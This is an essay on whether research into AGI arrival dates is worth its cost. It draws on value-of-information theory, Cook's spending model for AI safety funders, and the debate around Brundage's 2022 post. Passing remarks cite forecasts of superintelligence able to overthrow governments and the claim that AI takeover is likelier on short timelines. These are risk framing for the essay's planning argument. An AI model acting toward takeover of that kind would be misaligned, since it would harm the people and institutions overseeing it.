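# How much effort to spend forecasting when AGI will arrive, when the evidence cannot settle it

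## When research on an uncertain date is worth its cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which it arrives. Governments, charities, AI companies and individual researchers rely on timelines, stated or unstated, to set priorities, since someone who expects AGI in two years will spend money differently from someone who expects it in twenty-five. Forecasting the date is now a small research field with its own surveys, tournaments and models. Most of the people in it could be doing other useful work, so how much forecasting to do is partly a question about allocating resources. Decision theorists worked out how to treat such questions in the 1960s.

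Forecasts were still far apart in 2026. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, a median year of 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before some of the year's most relevant evidence appeared.

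### Why the date stays open

AGI has never arrived before, so forecasters can't count past cases the way an insurer counts house fires. They have to rely on other evidence, such as the history of other inventions or the record of AI benchmarks, and their forecasts depend heavily on which evidence they choose.

Feedback is slow too. Someone who forecast AGI for 2045 may wait two decades to learn how good the forecast was. Until then, feedback comes only from nearer milestones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic,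 and only slightly. The LEAP survey, for example, asked how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported a model that managed 3.1 hours. Errors like this are a reason to move long timelines earlier, but it is hard to say by how much, because nobody knows how closely an error about a benchmark in 2026 tracks an error about AGI in 2050.

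People also disagree about what would count as AGI. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. The LEAP definition requires a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could plausibly pass either test years before the other, so the two forecasts differ partly because they predict different events.

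The trend that forecasters lean on most can be extended in several ways. METR's time horizon is the length of task, again measured in skilled human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. To get from 3 hours and 6 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over nine doublings. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gives the average over six years as one doubling every seven months, and at that pace the nine doublings end in late 2031. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, which ends them in mid-2029. (Both dates assume that the 80% horizon keeps to the stated pace.)

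Measurement errors matter less than the shape of the curve. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but that is only about 1.2 doublings, or five to eight months. On the shape of the curve, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a trend fitted to the easier stretch may predict later progress poorly.

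It is also unclear how well the benchmark represents real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work there are far shorter than the benchmark trend implies, and that the gap is growing. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the capabilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one of its tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster who accepts all these findings could still project a straight line, a line that bends down as tasks get messier, or a line that bends up as AI speeds up AI research. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes that the evidence cannot pin down the date.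 That seems right to me only in the sense that it applies to all three projections, and it is no argument against studying any part of the problem.

### Which questions research can answer

The question of when AGI will arrive contains smaller questions, and a small team can settle some of them in months. For example, METR's staff spent a few months inside Anthropic, with deep access to the company's data, studying how much AI is already speeding up AI research. They estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives these details and describes how people responded. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for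 the year, and many readers shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz made only minor updates because he had made the large ones earlier. The value of a study can therefore depend heavily on what the reader already believes. This study also has a gap, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration.

Events may soon settle other questions, which makes research on them less valuable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree mainly over whether AI systems working with a fixed stock of computing power could improve AI so quickly that ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years and says the evidence does not support a high probability. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Research can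 inform the dispute a little, but nobody has yet seen AI run the whole research process, and Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that this happens in 2027. If events will answer the question in a year or two anyway, a study that gives part of the answer now is worth only the better decisions it allows in the meantime. Those decisions may still matter a great deal, because people may need to prepare for the same event that settles the question.

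Some questions are too vague for research or time to settle. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027", and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that it comes with no definition. Benaich grades his predictions each year (two of the previous ten came true, five partly and three not at all), but this one can't be graded as written. It needs a definition, which takes an afternoon to write, rather than more data. The LEAP survey adds a procedure to its definition, under which AGI exists for the survey's purposes once more than half the panelists agree that it does. That leaves room for judgment, but it means somebody can eventually score the forecast.

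### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, rather than choosing now. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) set out the mathematics for businesses deciding how much to sample before they act. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) applied the same reasoning to a builder bidding for a contract and deciding how much to pay to see the lowest rival bid.

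Write $T$ for the truth (here, whether timelines are short or long), $a$ for a plan, and $u(a,T)$ for what the plan pays if $T$ is true. A planner who must choose now takes the plan with the best average payoff:

$$V_0=\max_a \sum_T P(T)\,u(a,T)$$

Perfect information is a hypothetical study that reveals $T$. The planner would then pick the best plan for each truth, so perfect information is worth

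$$\text{VPI}=\sum_T P(T)\,\max_a u(a,T)\;-\;V_0$$

A real study only produces some result $z$, which moves the planner's credences from $P(T)$ to $P(T\mid z)$ by Bayes' rule. Its value is

$$\text{VSI}=\sum_z P(z)\,\max_a \sum_T P(T\mid z)\,u(a,T)\;-\;V_0$$

and subtracting the cost of the study gives its net gain. If the same plan comes out best after every possible $z$, the sum equals $V_0$ and the study is worth nothing, however interesting its findings. A study is worth something only if some possible result would change the choice. The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, has the example of an investor who already prefers a high-risk stock. An expert who correctly foresees a rising market leaves that investor holding the same stock.

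### Three plans and two studies

Suppose a funder thinks short and long timelines are equally likely and must choose among three plans. The fast plan spends the whole budget on measures that work on today's systems, the slow plan builds a research field over many years, and the robust plan does some of each. The payoffs are invented and are in arbitrary units of good done. Tristan Cook's spending model is an attempt to derive such numbers.

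| Plan | Pays if short | Pays if long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Slow | 20 | 120 | 70 |
| Robust | 75 | 85 | 80 |

If the funder chooses now, it takes the robust plan and expects 80. With perfect information it would collect 100 half the time and 120 the other half, an average of 110. That information is therefore worth 30, which is the most any study of timelines could be worth to this funder. The funder's average regret is also 30, because the robust plan yields 25 less than the best plan if timelines are short and 35 less if they are long.

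Now take a study that comes out "short" or "long" and is right 70% of the time, whichever is true. A "short" result raises the funder's credence in short timelines from 50% to 70%, and a "long" result lowers it to 30%. For a study that is right 60% of the time the figures are 60% and 40%. The expected payoffs then look like this:

| Study and result | Fast | Slow | Robust | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
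| 70% study, "short" | 82 | 50 | 78 | Fast |
| 70% study, "long" | 58 | 90 | 82 | Slow |
| 60% study, "short" | 76 | 60 | 79 | Robust |
| 60% study, "long" | 64 | 80 | 81 | Robust |

With the 70% study, the funder expects 82 or 90, each half the time. The average is 86, so the study is worth 6. With the 60% study, the funder keeps the robust plan after either result and expects 79 or 81. The average is 80, the same as without the study, so the study is worth 0. It gives some information about timelines, but too little to change the choice, because the fast plan beats the robust one only when credence in short timelines is above about 64%, and the slow plan does so only when it is below about 39%.

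A study should also be judged against its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same time or money. If the 70% study takes a tenth of the budget, the funder gives up a tenth of the 80 that the robust plan would have produced, or 8, which is more than the 6 the study is worth. To break even, the study would have to be right 72.5% of the time.

Small changes to the setting can change whether a study is worth its cost. Two funders with the same payoffs could split the cost, paying 4 each and gaining 6 each, which is a fair argument for publishing timeline research and funding it jointly. Removing the robust plan has a larger effect. The funder would then have to gamble on the fast or slow plan, with an expected payoff of 70, and the 60% study, previously worthless, would be worth 8. Timeline research is therefore worth most to people who cannot hedge. Delay lowers a study's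 value. If waiting for the 70% study cut the fast plan's payoff under short timelines from 100 to 90, the study would be worth 4 instead of 6.

In a real calculation, the study's accuracy is the least reliable number. A drug company can estimate how often its trials mislead because it has run many. Nobody has a record of timeline studies checked against the arrival of AGI, so "right 70% of the time" is itself a guess. In the formulas, information never has negative value before costs, but this holds only if the planner knows how far to trust it. A funder who mistook the 60% study for an 80% one would switch to the fast plan or the slow plan, with a true expected value of 76 or 80, and end up 2 worse off on average than with no study.

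### When to stop

Opportunity cost implies that research should stop when the next unit of effort would gain less than it would in its best other use. Raiffa and Schlaifer add a ceiling that is easier to compute. Further study is never worth more than the loss that better information could still remove. For the funder, that ceiling starts at 30 and falls to 24 after the 70% study.

The rule can give different answers for a single study and for several studies together. One 60% study is worth nothing to the funder, so applying the rule one study at a time would mean never starting. Two independent 60% studies are worth 2.8 together, because they agree 52% of the time, and when they agree they move the funder's credence to about 69% or 31%, far enough to change the plan. It therefore makes sense to estimate the value of a whole programme of work as well as its next step. This calculation assumes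 that the studies are independent, but most timeline forecasts draw on the same benchmarks and the same few trends, and a second study of the same data adds less than an independent one would.

Returns diminish partly because of that overlap and partly because people tend to look at the most informative evidence first. Raiffa and Schlaifer note that even a very small experiment often removes much of the loss from acting without information. The gains must eventually shrink, because no amount of research can be worth more than perfect information. ErnestScribbler's check of the METR trend looks like late-stage work, when the gains are already small. Over nine doublings of seven months each, a 10% change in the doubling time moves the end date by about half a year, which is too little to matter to a funder choosing between a three-year plan and a twenty-year plan. But the check should be judged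 by what it might have found, including a serious error.

More research is likely to move a credence less if the credence is resilient, meaning that the person holding it expects it to shift little with further evidence or thought. Resilience is separate from confidence. Someone might give 50% both to a coin landing heads and to an unfamiliar Peruvian town lying above 1,000 metres. An hour's research would leave the first credence at 50% but move the second to nearly 0 or nearly 100%. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms* sensibly excludes shifts that would come from a decline in the forecaster's own judgment, such as from a brain injury.

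The funder's credence in short timelines is resilient enough if no affordable study is likely to push it past either threshold, above 64% or below 39%. In that case the funder should stop forecasting and carry out the robust plan, even though 50% is as uncertain as a credence can be. Events can still change a credence that another month of reading would not. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis told an interviewer in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he had moved to 2028 or 2029. The article attributes part of the change to the progress of AI agents. Hassabis also acknowledged that some of the urgent language was meant to make governments take notice, so his beliefs may have shifted less than his words suggest. A funder who stops forecasting can decide in advance which developments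 would be large enough to reopen the question, and watching for them costs far less than continuing to study the date.

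## A spending model that puts a value on better timelines

The payoffs for the fast, slow and robust plans were invented. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) calculates comparable numbers by modelling a charitable funder that wants AGI to go well and must decide how quickly to spend its money. In that model, a funder that is sure of the wrong timeline loses a great deal, but one whose credence shifts by a few percentage points gains almost nothing from adjusting its spending.

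### How money turns into success

Cook and Corlouer (2022) had published the underlying model two months earlier in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In the model, a funder starts with $4 billion. Each year it can buy research, which covers technical knowledge and skilled safety researchers, or influence, which is some control over how others develop AGI. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

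Spending quickly is wasteful in this model. Doubling a year's research budget speeds up the growth of research by only 23%, and influence loses half its value in under three years. But waiting is risky, because AGI may arrive before the money is spent, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

Research and influence together make up the funder's preparedness, $S$. If AGI arrives at time $t$, the chance that it goes well is

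$$Q(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-l\,(S(t)-S_0)}}$$

which is an S-shaped curve. $S_0$ is the preparedness at which the chance is 50%, and $l$ sets how steep the curve is. Extra money does the most good in the steep middle. In the medium-difficulty case, which Cook uses for the main examples, the chance starts at 10%.

The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so it averages over its timeline, $p(t)$:

$$U=\int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-\delta t}\,dt$$

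Cook defines utility, $U$, as the probability that AGI goes well, with later successes counting for less. The discount rate $\delta$ is 2% a year, to allow for other catastrophes that would make the work useless. A success in 2100 therefore counts for 21% as much as one in 2022. A computer then searches for the schedule of yearly spending that maximizes $U$. The best schedule depends heavily on the timeline. At medium difficulty, Cook and Corlouer's funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year during the 2020s if the median date for AGI is 2030, and about 12% if it is 2040.

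### Two timelines and a credence between them

Cook's funder is unsure which of two timelines is right. Timeline A has a median of 2027. Timeline B has a median of 2039 and follows the community forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. The funder's overall timeline is a mixture of the two, weighted by its credence in A.

| Credence in A | 25% chance by | Median | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
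| 100% | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
| 75% | 2025 | 2028 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2026 | 2030 | 2041 |
| 25% | 2027 | 2033 | 2051 |
| 0% | 2030 | 2039 | 2060 |

Write $S_p$ for the best schedule at credence $p$. Suppose the funder does some thinking and moves from $p$ to $p'$. It gains

$$G=U(S_{p'}\mid p')-U(S_p\mid p')$$

Both terms use the new credence. The first measures how well the new schedule does, and the second measures how well the old schedule would have done. $G$ can't be negative, because $S_{p'}$ is by definition the best schedule for $p'$. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's formulas, the value of a study is the average of $G$ over all the results the study might produce.

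### What the right schedule is worth

Cook gives worked figures for a funder who is certain of one timeline when the other is true. The main model is the one described above. In the capacity model, the funder holds a stock of skills, people and trust, which it can let grow or use up in a burst of direct work. Cook therefore thinks this version suits individuals and teams better.

| Model and true timeline | Wrong schedule | Right schedule | Gain |
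|---|---|---|---|
| Main, A true | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Main, B true | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity, A true | 0.113 | 0.134 | 19% |
| Capacity, B true | 0.148 | 0.217 | 47% |

Cook's opening summary does not match these figures. It gives a gain of 40% for moving from near certainty in B to A, and 20% for moving from A to B. However, 0.213 is 20% more than 0.178, and 0.172 is 35% more than 0.127, so the larger gain comes from moving from A to B. The summary probably swaps the two directions, since Cook's discussion concludes that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. The worked figures are more reliable, and they fit how the model works. A funder who spends early and turns out to have until 2039 has given up years of growth on its money and bought influence that fades long before AGI arrives.

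These gains are for someone who switches from complete confidence in one timeline to complete confidence in the other, and an undecided funder has less to gain. With a credence of 50% and B's schedule, it can expect 0.175, the average of 0.178 and 0.172. If it learned which timeline was right, it could expect 0.1925, the average of 0.213 and 0.172. The answer is therefore worth at most 0.0175, or 10% of what the funder already expects, and somewhat less if the funder follows a schedule designed for a 50% credence. In the capacity model, the same calculation gives at most 6%. That model has the largest gain in the table, 47%, but only someone who is sure of A could gain that much, and an undecided funder would do better following B's schedule anyway.

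Cook finds little or no gain from changes in credence of less than ten percentage points, and very little even from a move between 40% and 60%. Small departures from the best spending schedule barely reduce its value, so the gain grows roughly with the square of the shift in credence. A smooth curve fitted to the main model's four figures gives a gain of about 0.2% for a move from 50% to 60%, 0.9% for a move from 50% to 70%, and 5 or 6% for a move from 50% to certainty in either direction. The actual results are less smooth than this curve, because in the main model a small rise in credence in A can push spending much earlier.

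Whether a 0.2% gain is negligible depends on the size of the budget. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, 10% more money raises utility by 4.7%. At that rate, a 0.2% gain is worth 17 million dollars to the funder, which would pay for a lot of timeline research. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the standard case assumes a steeper success curve than Cook's examples, but it shows why a large funder could reasonably pay for studies that would waste most individuals' time.

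All of this assumes that the funder would follow the best spending schedule once it knew it. Cook and Corlouer estimated that people funding work on AI risk were spending at most 3% of their capital a year. That is far below the best rate for a 2030 median, and well below the roughly 10% they found for a 2050 median at medium difficulty. A funder spending that little should spend more whichever timeline is right, and learning whether A or B is right would change only how much more. Cook estimates that moving from the actual rate to the best one would gain about as much as the largest possible correction to timelines.

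### The cost of stopping to think

In an appendix, Cook offers a toy model of the opportunity cost of forecasting, along with a warning that it is highly flawed. Someone stops work for $T$ years to think about timelines, then works for $L$ years until AGI arrives. If $u_{\text{old}}$ is the value of a year's work under the old plan and $u_{\text{new}}$ its value under the new plan, both judged by the new credence, the person comes out ahead when

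$$T\,u_{\text{old}} < L\,(u_{\text{new}}-u_{\text{old}})$$

For example, if a better plan makes each year's work 20% more valuable and five years remain to use it, it was worth spending up to a year thinking. People who learn that they have more time than they thought benefit more, because they can use the better plan for more years.

Nobody knows beforehand how far their credence will move, so the decision to start thinking depends on resilience. Cook's example is someone with a 60% credence in A who sees a one-in-four chance of staying at 60%, a one-in-four chance of falling to 20% and an even chance of rising to 80%. These possibilities must average 60%, because anyone who expected to end up higher should raise their credence immediately. With ten years left, and using the same smooth curve as before, it would be worth this person spending up to about seven weeks on full-time thought.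 For someone else at 60% who expects to finish at either 55% or 65%, the limit would be about two days. The first person should think for more than twenty times as long because their credence is less resilient.

The toy model treats thinking and working as alternatives, although most people can think about timelines alongside their jobs. It also judges a period of thought only after it ends, so it has no rule for stopping partway. A later forum essay, *with the future of the world in your hands*, handles stopping better. It starts with a 50% chance of success, which thinking can raise to at most 95%, and defines a half-life as the time it takes to do half of all the learning one will ever do. One half-life of thought raises the chance to 72.5%, and a second adds only about 11 points. Because the gains shrink, the opportunity-cost rule gives a point at which to stop.

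### How far to trust the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs. Cook guessed their values, spending as little as five minutes on some. The starting budget shows how fragile such guesses can be. It rests on an estimate that about 15% of the money committed to effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources) would go to AI risk. More than half of the committed money was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, a month before Cook published the timeline results. Without that fortune, 15% comes to about $2.3 billion. In the model's standard case, halving the budget lowers utility by 31%, three times the maximum gain to an undecided funder from learning which timeline is right.

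When Cook replaced most of the fixed guesses with wide ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. Cook expects better timelines to be worth less in this version, which seems right, since a schedule that must work under many assumptions can't be closely fitted to any one timeline. In a rival model, from the forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the recommended rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with aggressive timelines. If that model is closer to the truth, the right schedule depends much less on when AGI arrives, so knowing the date is worth less.

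Other assumptions, including that there is a single funder, probably lead the model to undervalue better timelines. With several funders, each has to guess what the others will do, and if most of them spend too slowly, the most productive opportunities are still open. Cook points out that someone who then becomes convinced of short timelines gains more than the model's 20%.

Restricting the funder to two timelines also limits what it can learn. Even if it becomes certain of B, the middle half of its forecast still runs from 2030 to 2060. The 10% ceiling therefore applies only to research that distinguishes A from B, and a study that revealed the actual year could be worth far more. As a rough indication, Cook and Corlouer find that utility rises by 36% if the funder gets six months' notice of AGI and can spend a tenth of its money in that time. Cook's own results assume no warning. The 36%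 figure is shaky because Cook and Corlouer's formula for late spending gives different answers depending on whether money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Still, it suggests that a funder who gives up on forecasting the date should at least have a plan for the last few months.

The model's largest omission is probably the choice of which research to buy. The funder decides only when to spend and how to divide the money between research and influence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that safety research on current machine learning methods is more likely to be useful if timelines are short. A funder who learned that AGI was near could then switch to that research as well as spend faster, so the news would be worth more than Cook's model allows. The model also makes success equally difficult under both timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't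 Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of each timeline from how much good a given strategy would do if that timeline came true, and notes the common argument that AI takeover is more likely if timelines are short. If the two timelines differ in difficulty, a funder needs to study that difference as well as the date. However, the policy researcher Miles Brundage has argued that most useful actions don't depend on timelines at all. If he is right, a model that includes only spending decisions overstates how much timelines matter to people who aren't funders.

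### The 2022 dates in 2026

Metaculus, the source of timeline B, has since moved most of the way to A. In October 2022 its community's median for the first general AI system was 2040. The median is now November 2030, with a middle half from March 2028 to October 2036. An earlier snapshot of the same question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), already had a median of April 2030, but its middle half was three years wider. The current median is about four years away, which is close to what Cook called short timelines, since A's median was between four and five years away in 2022. A funder that had followed Metaculus would have made most of the move from B to A without doing its own research.

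The passing of time alone would have moved forecasts later. Under timeline A, AGI had a little under an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and under B it had roughly a one in eight chance. A funder who started with 50% on A and learned only that AGI had not arrived should now put about 40% on it. Forecasts moved earlier anyway because AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

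A's median of 2027 still has prominent support. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that milestone, an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone is narrower than AGI but could bring AGI soon afterwards. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people who worry about AI takeover, most think the extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 is later than B's ever was, so serious forecasts now differ by more than the twelve years between Cook's two medians. Settling the question could therefore be worth more than Cook found. A funder could check by entering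 a pair of timelines from the current debate into Cook's public notebook.

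## The argument that timeline research was overrated

Cook's funder can always use a better forecast, because it can spend its large budget faster or slower. Most people who argue about timelines control no such budget, and *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (Miles Brundage, 2022) argues that a better forecast would change little of what they do. Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, guessed that people had already put at least dozens of person-years into the question, and possibly hundreds or thousands. He didn't know how much work was still going on, so he gave no figure for how far to cut it. He also thought that people with special knowledge or skills should continue.

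Brundage gave six reasons. One was that people who have resisted the existing evidence probably won't be persuaded by slightly more of it, and that governments can act without complete agreement. Another was that in about a decade of AI policy work, Brundage had seldom seen a case where a more confident timeline would have helped much. A third, which Brundage called the weakest, was that effective altruists might damage their reputation if they seemed to prefer speculation to practical work. Several commenters rejected this reason. One knew people outside the movement who had found forecasts of AGI more convincing than descriptions of the alignment problem (getting AI to do what people intend).

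### The easy gains

In Brundage's account, timeline research was meant to reduce uncertainty for people making decisions and to give them evidence to persuade others that AGI was worth taking seriously. By 2022 there was already plenty of evidence for persuasion. Surveys showed that AI researchers thought AGI this century was plausible, and government reports mentioned it without dismissing it. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook, had also taken it seriously in a published book. The remaining work was mostly to increase confidence, refine definitions and find out why forecasts changed with the wording of the question.

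One commenter thought it was still valuable to distinguish a 1% chance of AGI by 2100 from a chance above 10%, but much less valuable to distinguish a one-third chance by 2050 from a two-thirds chance. Someone then asked about a 50% chance by 2050 versus a 50% chance by 2027. That gap is close to the one between serious forecasts in 2026, and much bigger than those the commenter had dismissed.

People still had a lot to learn about timelines in 2022, as the later shift in the Metaculus forecast shows. But they learned most of it from new AI systems, which would have appeared without any timeline research, so the shift is weak evidence that Brundage was wrong about the research.

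### Advance knowledge that is hard to use

Even a correct forecast may be hard to act on. Brundage drew on David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can steer it easily but don't know enough about its effects to steer it well. By the time they know, too many people depend on it for governments to change it easily. In 1900, for example, a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, but it didn't know how much traffic and smog they would bring. By 1960 it knew, but it had rebuilt itself around roads. Collingridge proposed that governments choose policies they can reverse, and revise them as they learn.

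Timeline research offers only a limited way out of the dilemma. It provides information early, but governments mostly need to know what the technology will do, and they can't learn much about that from a date. Forecasts are also less valuable when policies are reversible, because a government that can easily undo a mistake loses less by guessing wrong. But revising a policy takes time. If a legislature needs two years to change a rule and AI changes completely in one, the rule isn't reversible in practice. A government choosing between rules it can revise and stricter precautions therefore still needs some idea of how fast AI will progress.

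Brundage's main evidence was his experience at OpenAI. AI became much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022, as he and some colleagues had confidently expected because they knew what OpenAI and other companies were working on. Expecting this didn't help them prepare very much. Somebody still had to analyse each system's abilities and risks, some of which Brundage thought nobody could have anticipated. The staff also had to coordinate with other organisations and persuade people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. Better forecasts would have made only some of this work easier, and Brundage saw no reason why AGI would be very different.

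This is about as close as anyone has come to testing how useful a nearly perfect short-range forecast is, but it is one person's recollection of one group. The group also had few decisions that a forecast could change, since it was going to study the risks of OpenAI's models whatever it expected of 2022. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2020, or a regulator deciding whether to hire machine-learning specialists, could have done more with the same forecast. Part of the group's difficulty was that other people didn't believe the forecast, which is a reason to make forecasts more convincing.

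### Actions that suit every timeline

The most important claim for allocating research is that most useful actions are the same on any plausible timeline. Brundage accepted that someone who expects AGI in one year should act differently from someone who expects it in a hundred, but argued that between those extremes people should do the same things as fast as they can: assess AI systems' risks more rigorously, get rival companies to share what they know about safety, bring competent people into companies and governments, and start serious regulation. On this view, the robust plan would remain the best of the funder's three after almost any result a study could produce, so the study would be worth almost nothing.

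But even actions worth taking on every timeline can deserve more effort on some timelines than on others, and the actions on Brundage's list compete for the same people. One commenter agreed that the broad goals don't depend on timelines, but reported saying "Ugh, as usual, it all depends on AI timelines" about once a week in conversations about careers and recruitment. Policy careers tend to take longer than technical careers to have an impact, so shorter timelines favour technical work.

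Another commenter doubted that everything on the list was good, since regulation could backfire and well-meaning people who joined AI companies might have done more harm than good. Brundage conceded that the post should have separated actions that all reasonable observers would support from actions that looked good on his own model. If the doubt is about whether regulation works, a better forecast of when AGI will arrive won't resolve it.

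Carl Shulman, who researches risks from advanced AI, offered a counterexample. Some projects, such as funding a preferred AI lab at the frontier, would cost nearly all the money available to effective altruists. Their value depends on the probability that AGI arrives in time for them to matter. If that probability doubles, it is worth paying twice as much for the same result.

A timeline study is useful only if some possible result would change the choice, which can happen with a project like this. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the project costs $1 billion and does $4 billion worth of good if AGI arrives within ten years, and none otherwise. It is worth funding if the chance of AGI by then is above 25%. A funder starts at 20% and expects a study to move its estimate to either 10% or 30%, with equal probability. At 30% it would fund the project and expect a net gain of $200 million.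 There is a half chance of that result, so the study is worth $100 million. A funder who starts at 45% and expects the study to move its estimate to 35% or 55% would fund the project either way, so it gains nothing from the study.

Brundage replied that funding a lab could make sense on longer timelines too, because it might shape the industry's norms, and that if it was a bad idea the reason would probably be that it sped up competition. Even so, Brundage said that a rewritten post would mention Shulman's case as a prominent counterexample that justified some further timeline work. Another comment in the exchange extended the point to work outside AI. A technology that takes 30 years to have its effect is less than half as important to someone whose median for AGI is 20 years, because AGI will more likely than not arrive first. (This assumes that the technology matters little afterwards.)

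### Deadlines for safety research

A safety researcher agreed with much of Brundage's post but wanted better timelines to help choose research problems, and guessed that 25 to 50% of AI safety researchers would too. If AGI were five years away, this researcher would scale up the most promising existing methods, whatever their flaws. If it were ten years away, they would look for new ideas that people could scale up later. If it were twenty, they would build the field by clarifying the problems and mentoring newcomers. Ratios matter more than differences, so deciding between 5 and 10 years is much more important than deciding between 20 and 25. By ratio, Metaculus' move from 18 years to four is slightly larger than a move from 20 to 5, which would be enough to switch this researcher from building the field to scaling up existing methods.

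johnswentworth (2022) argues in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* that a much narrower range of dates matters. Researchers could build, test and deploy their best current idea for aligning AI in about 18 months. If AGI is further off than that, they should keep looking for better ideas. For recruitment, the threshold is about five years, because a talented beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress. Whether AGI is 10 or 30 years away may matter a lot for humanity's chances of survival, but it rarely changes what anyone should do.

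The same reasoning applies to one of the expensive projects, a plan to buy up most new high-end chips, which a commenter guessed Shulman had in mind. johnswentworth estimated that chip companies would respond by raising prices within months and production within about two years. If someone bought the companies themselves, he estimated, competitors would replace them in about five years. Only a funder who expects AGI within roughly five years should seriously consider the plan.

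Daniel Paleka objected that timelines also indicate whether the first dangerous AI will resemble today's. Methods for looking inside transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, might fail completely on another design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters and thought people should therefore study directly which design is likely. This is good advice where it's possible, but the arrival date can also affect the design. As Adam Jermyn pointed out, if humanity lost the ability to make chips, AGI would take much longer and researchers would have more time to invent other designs.

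In 2022, most people who forecast AGI were very confident that it was more than 18 months away, so by this rule alignment researchers could largely ignore the date. By the same rule, someone in 2026 who shares Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, if nobody slows down, should be thinking hard about deploying the best current idea.

A shorter deadline might still change research agendas less than the safety researcher expected. Nesov argues that even very incomplete research can be useful on short timelines, because early AIs that can do research could take it over. If so, someone with five years left has less reason to abandon an idea that needs ten years of work. A commenter asked whether this was motivated reasoning, since it suits people who already do long-term theoretical work. But METR found that AI probably explains most of the recent speed-up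 at Anthropic, which makes the handover easier to imagine than it was in 2022.

### Brundage's change of mind

Brundage had listed three kinds of evidence that would count against the 2022 conclusion:

- several historical cases in which people sensibly changed their plans because of timeline research, and couldn't have justified the change from what they already knew
- realistic examples of policies that should differ a lot between plausible timelines
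- timeline research that greatly helped other valuable work

The commenters suggested plenty of choices that might depend on the date, but hardly any cases in which a particular study had changed one.

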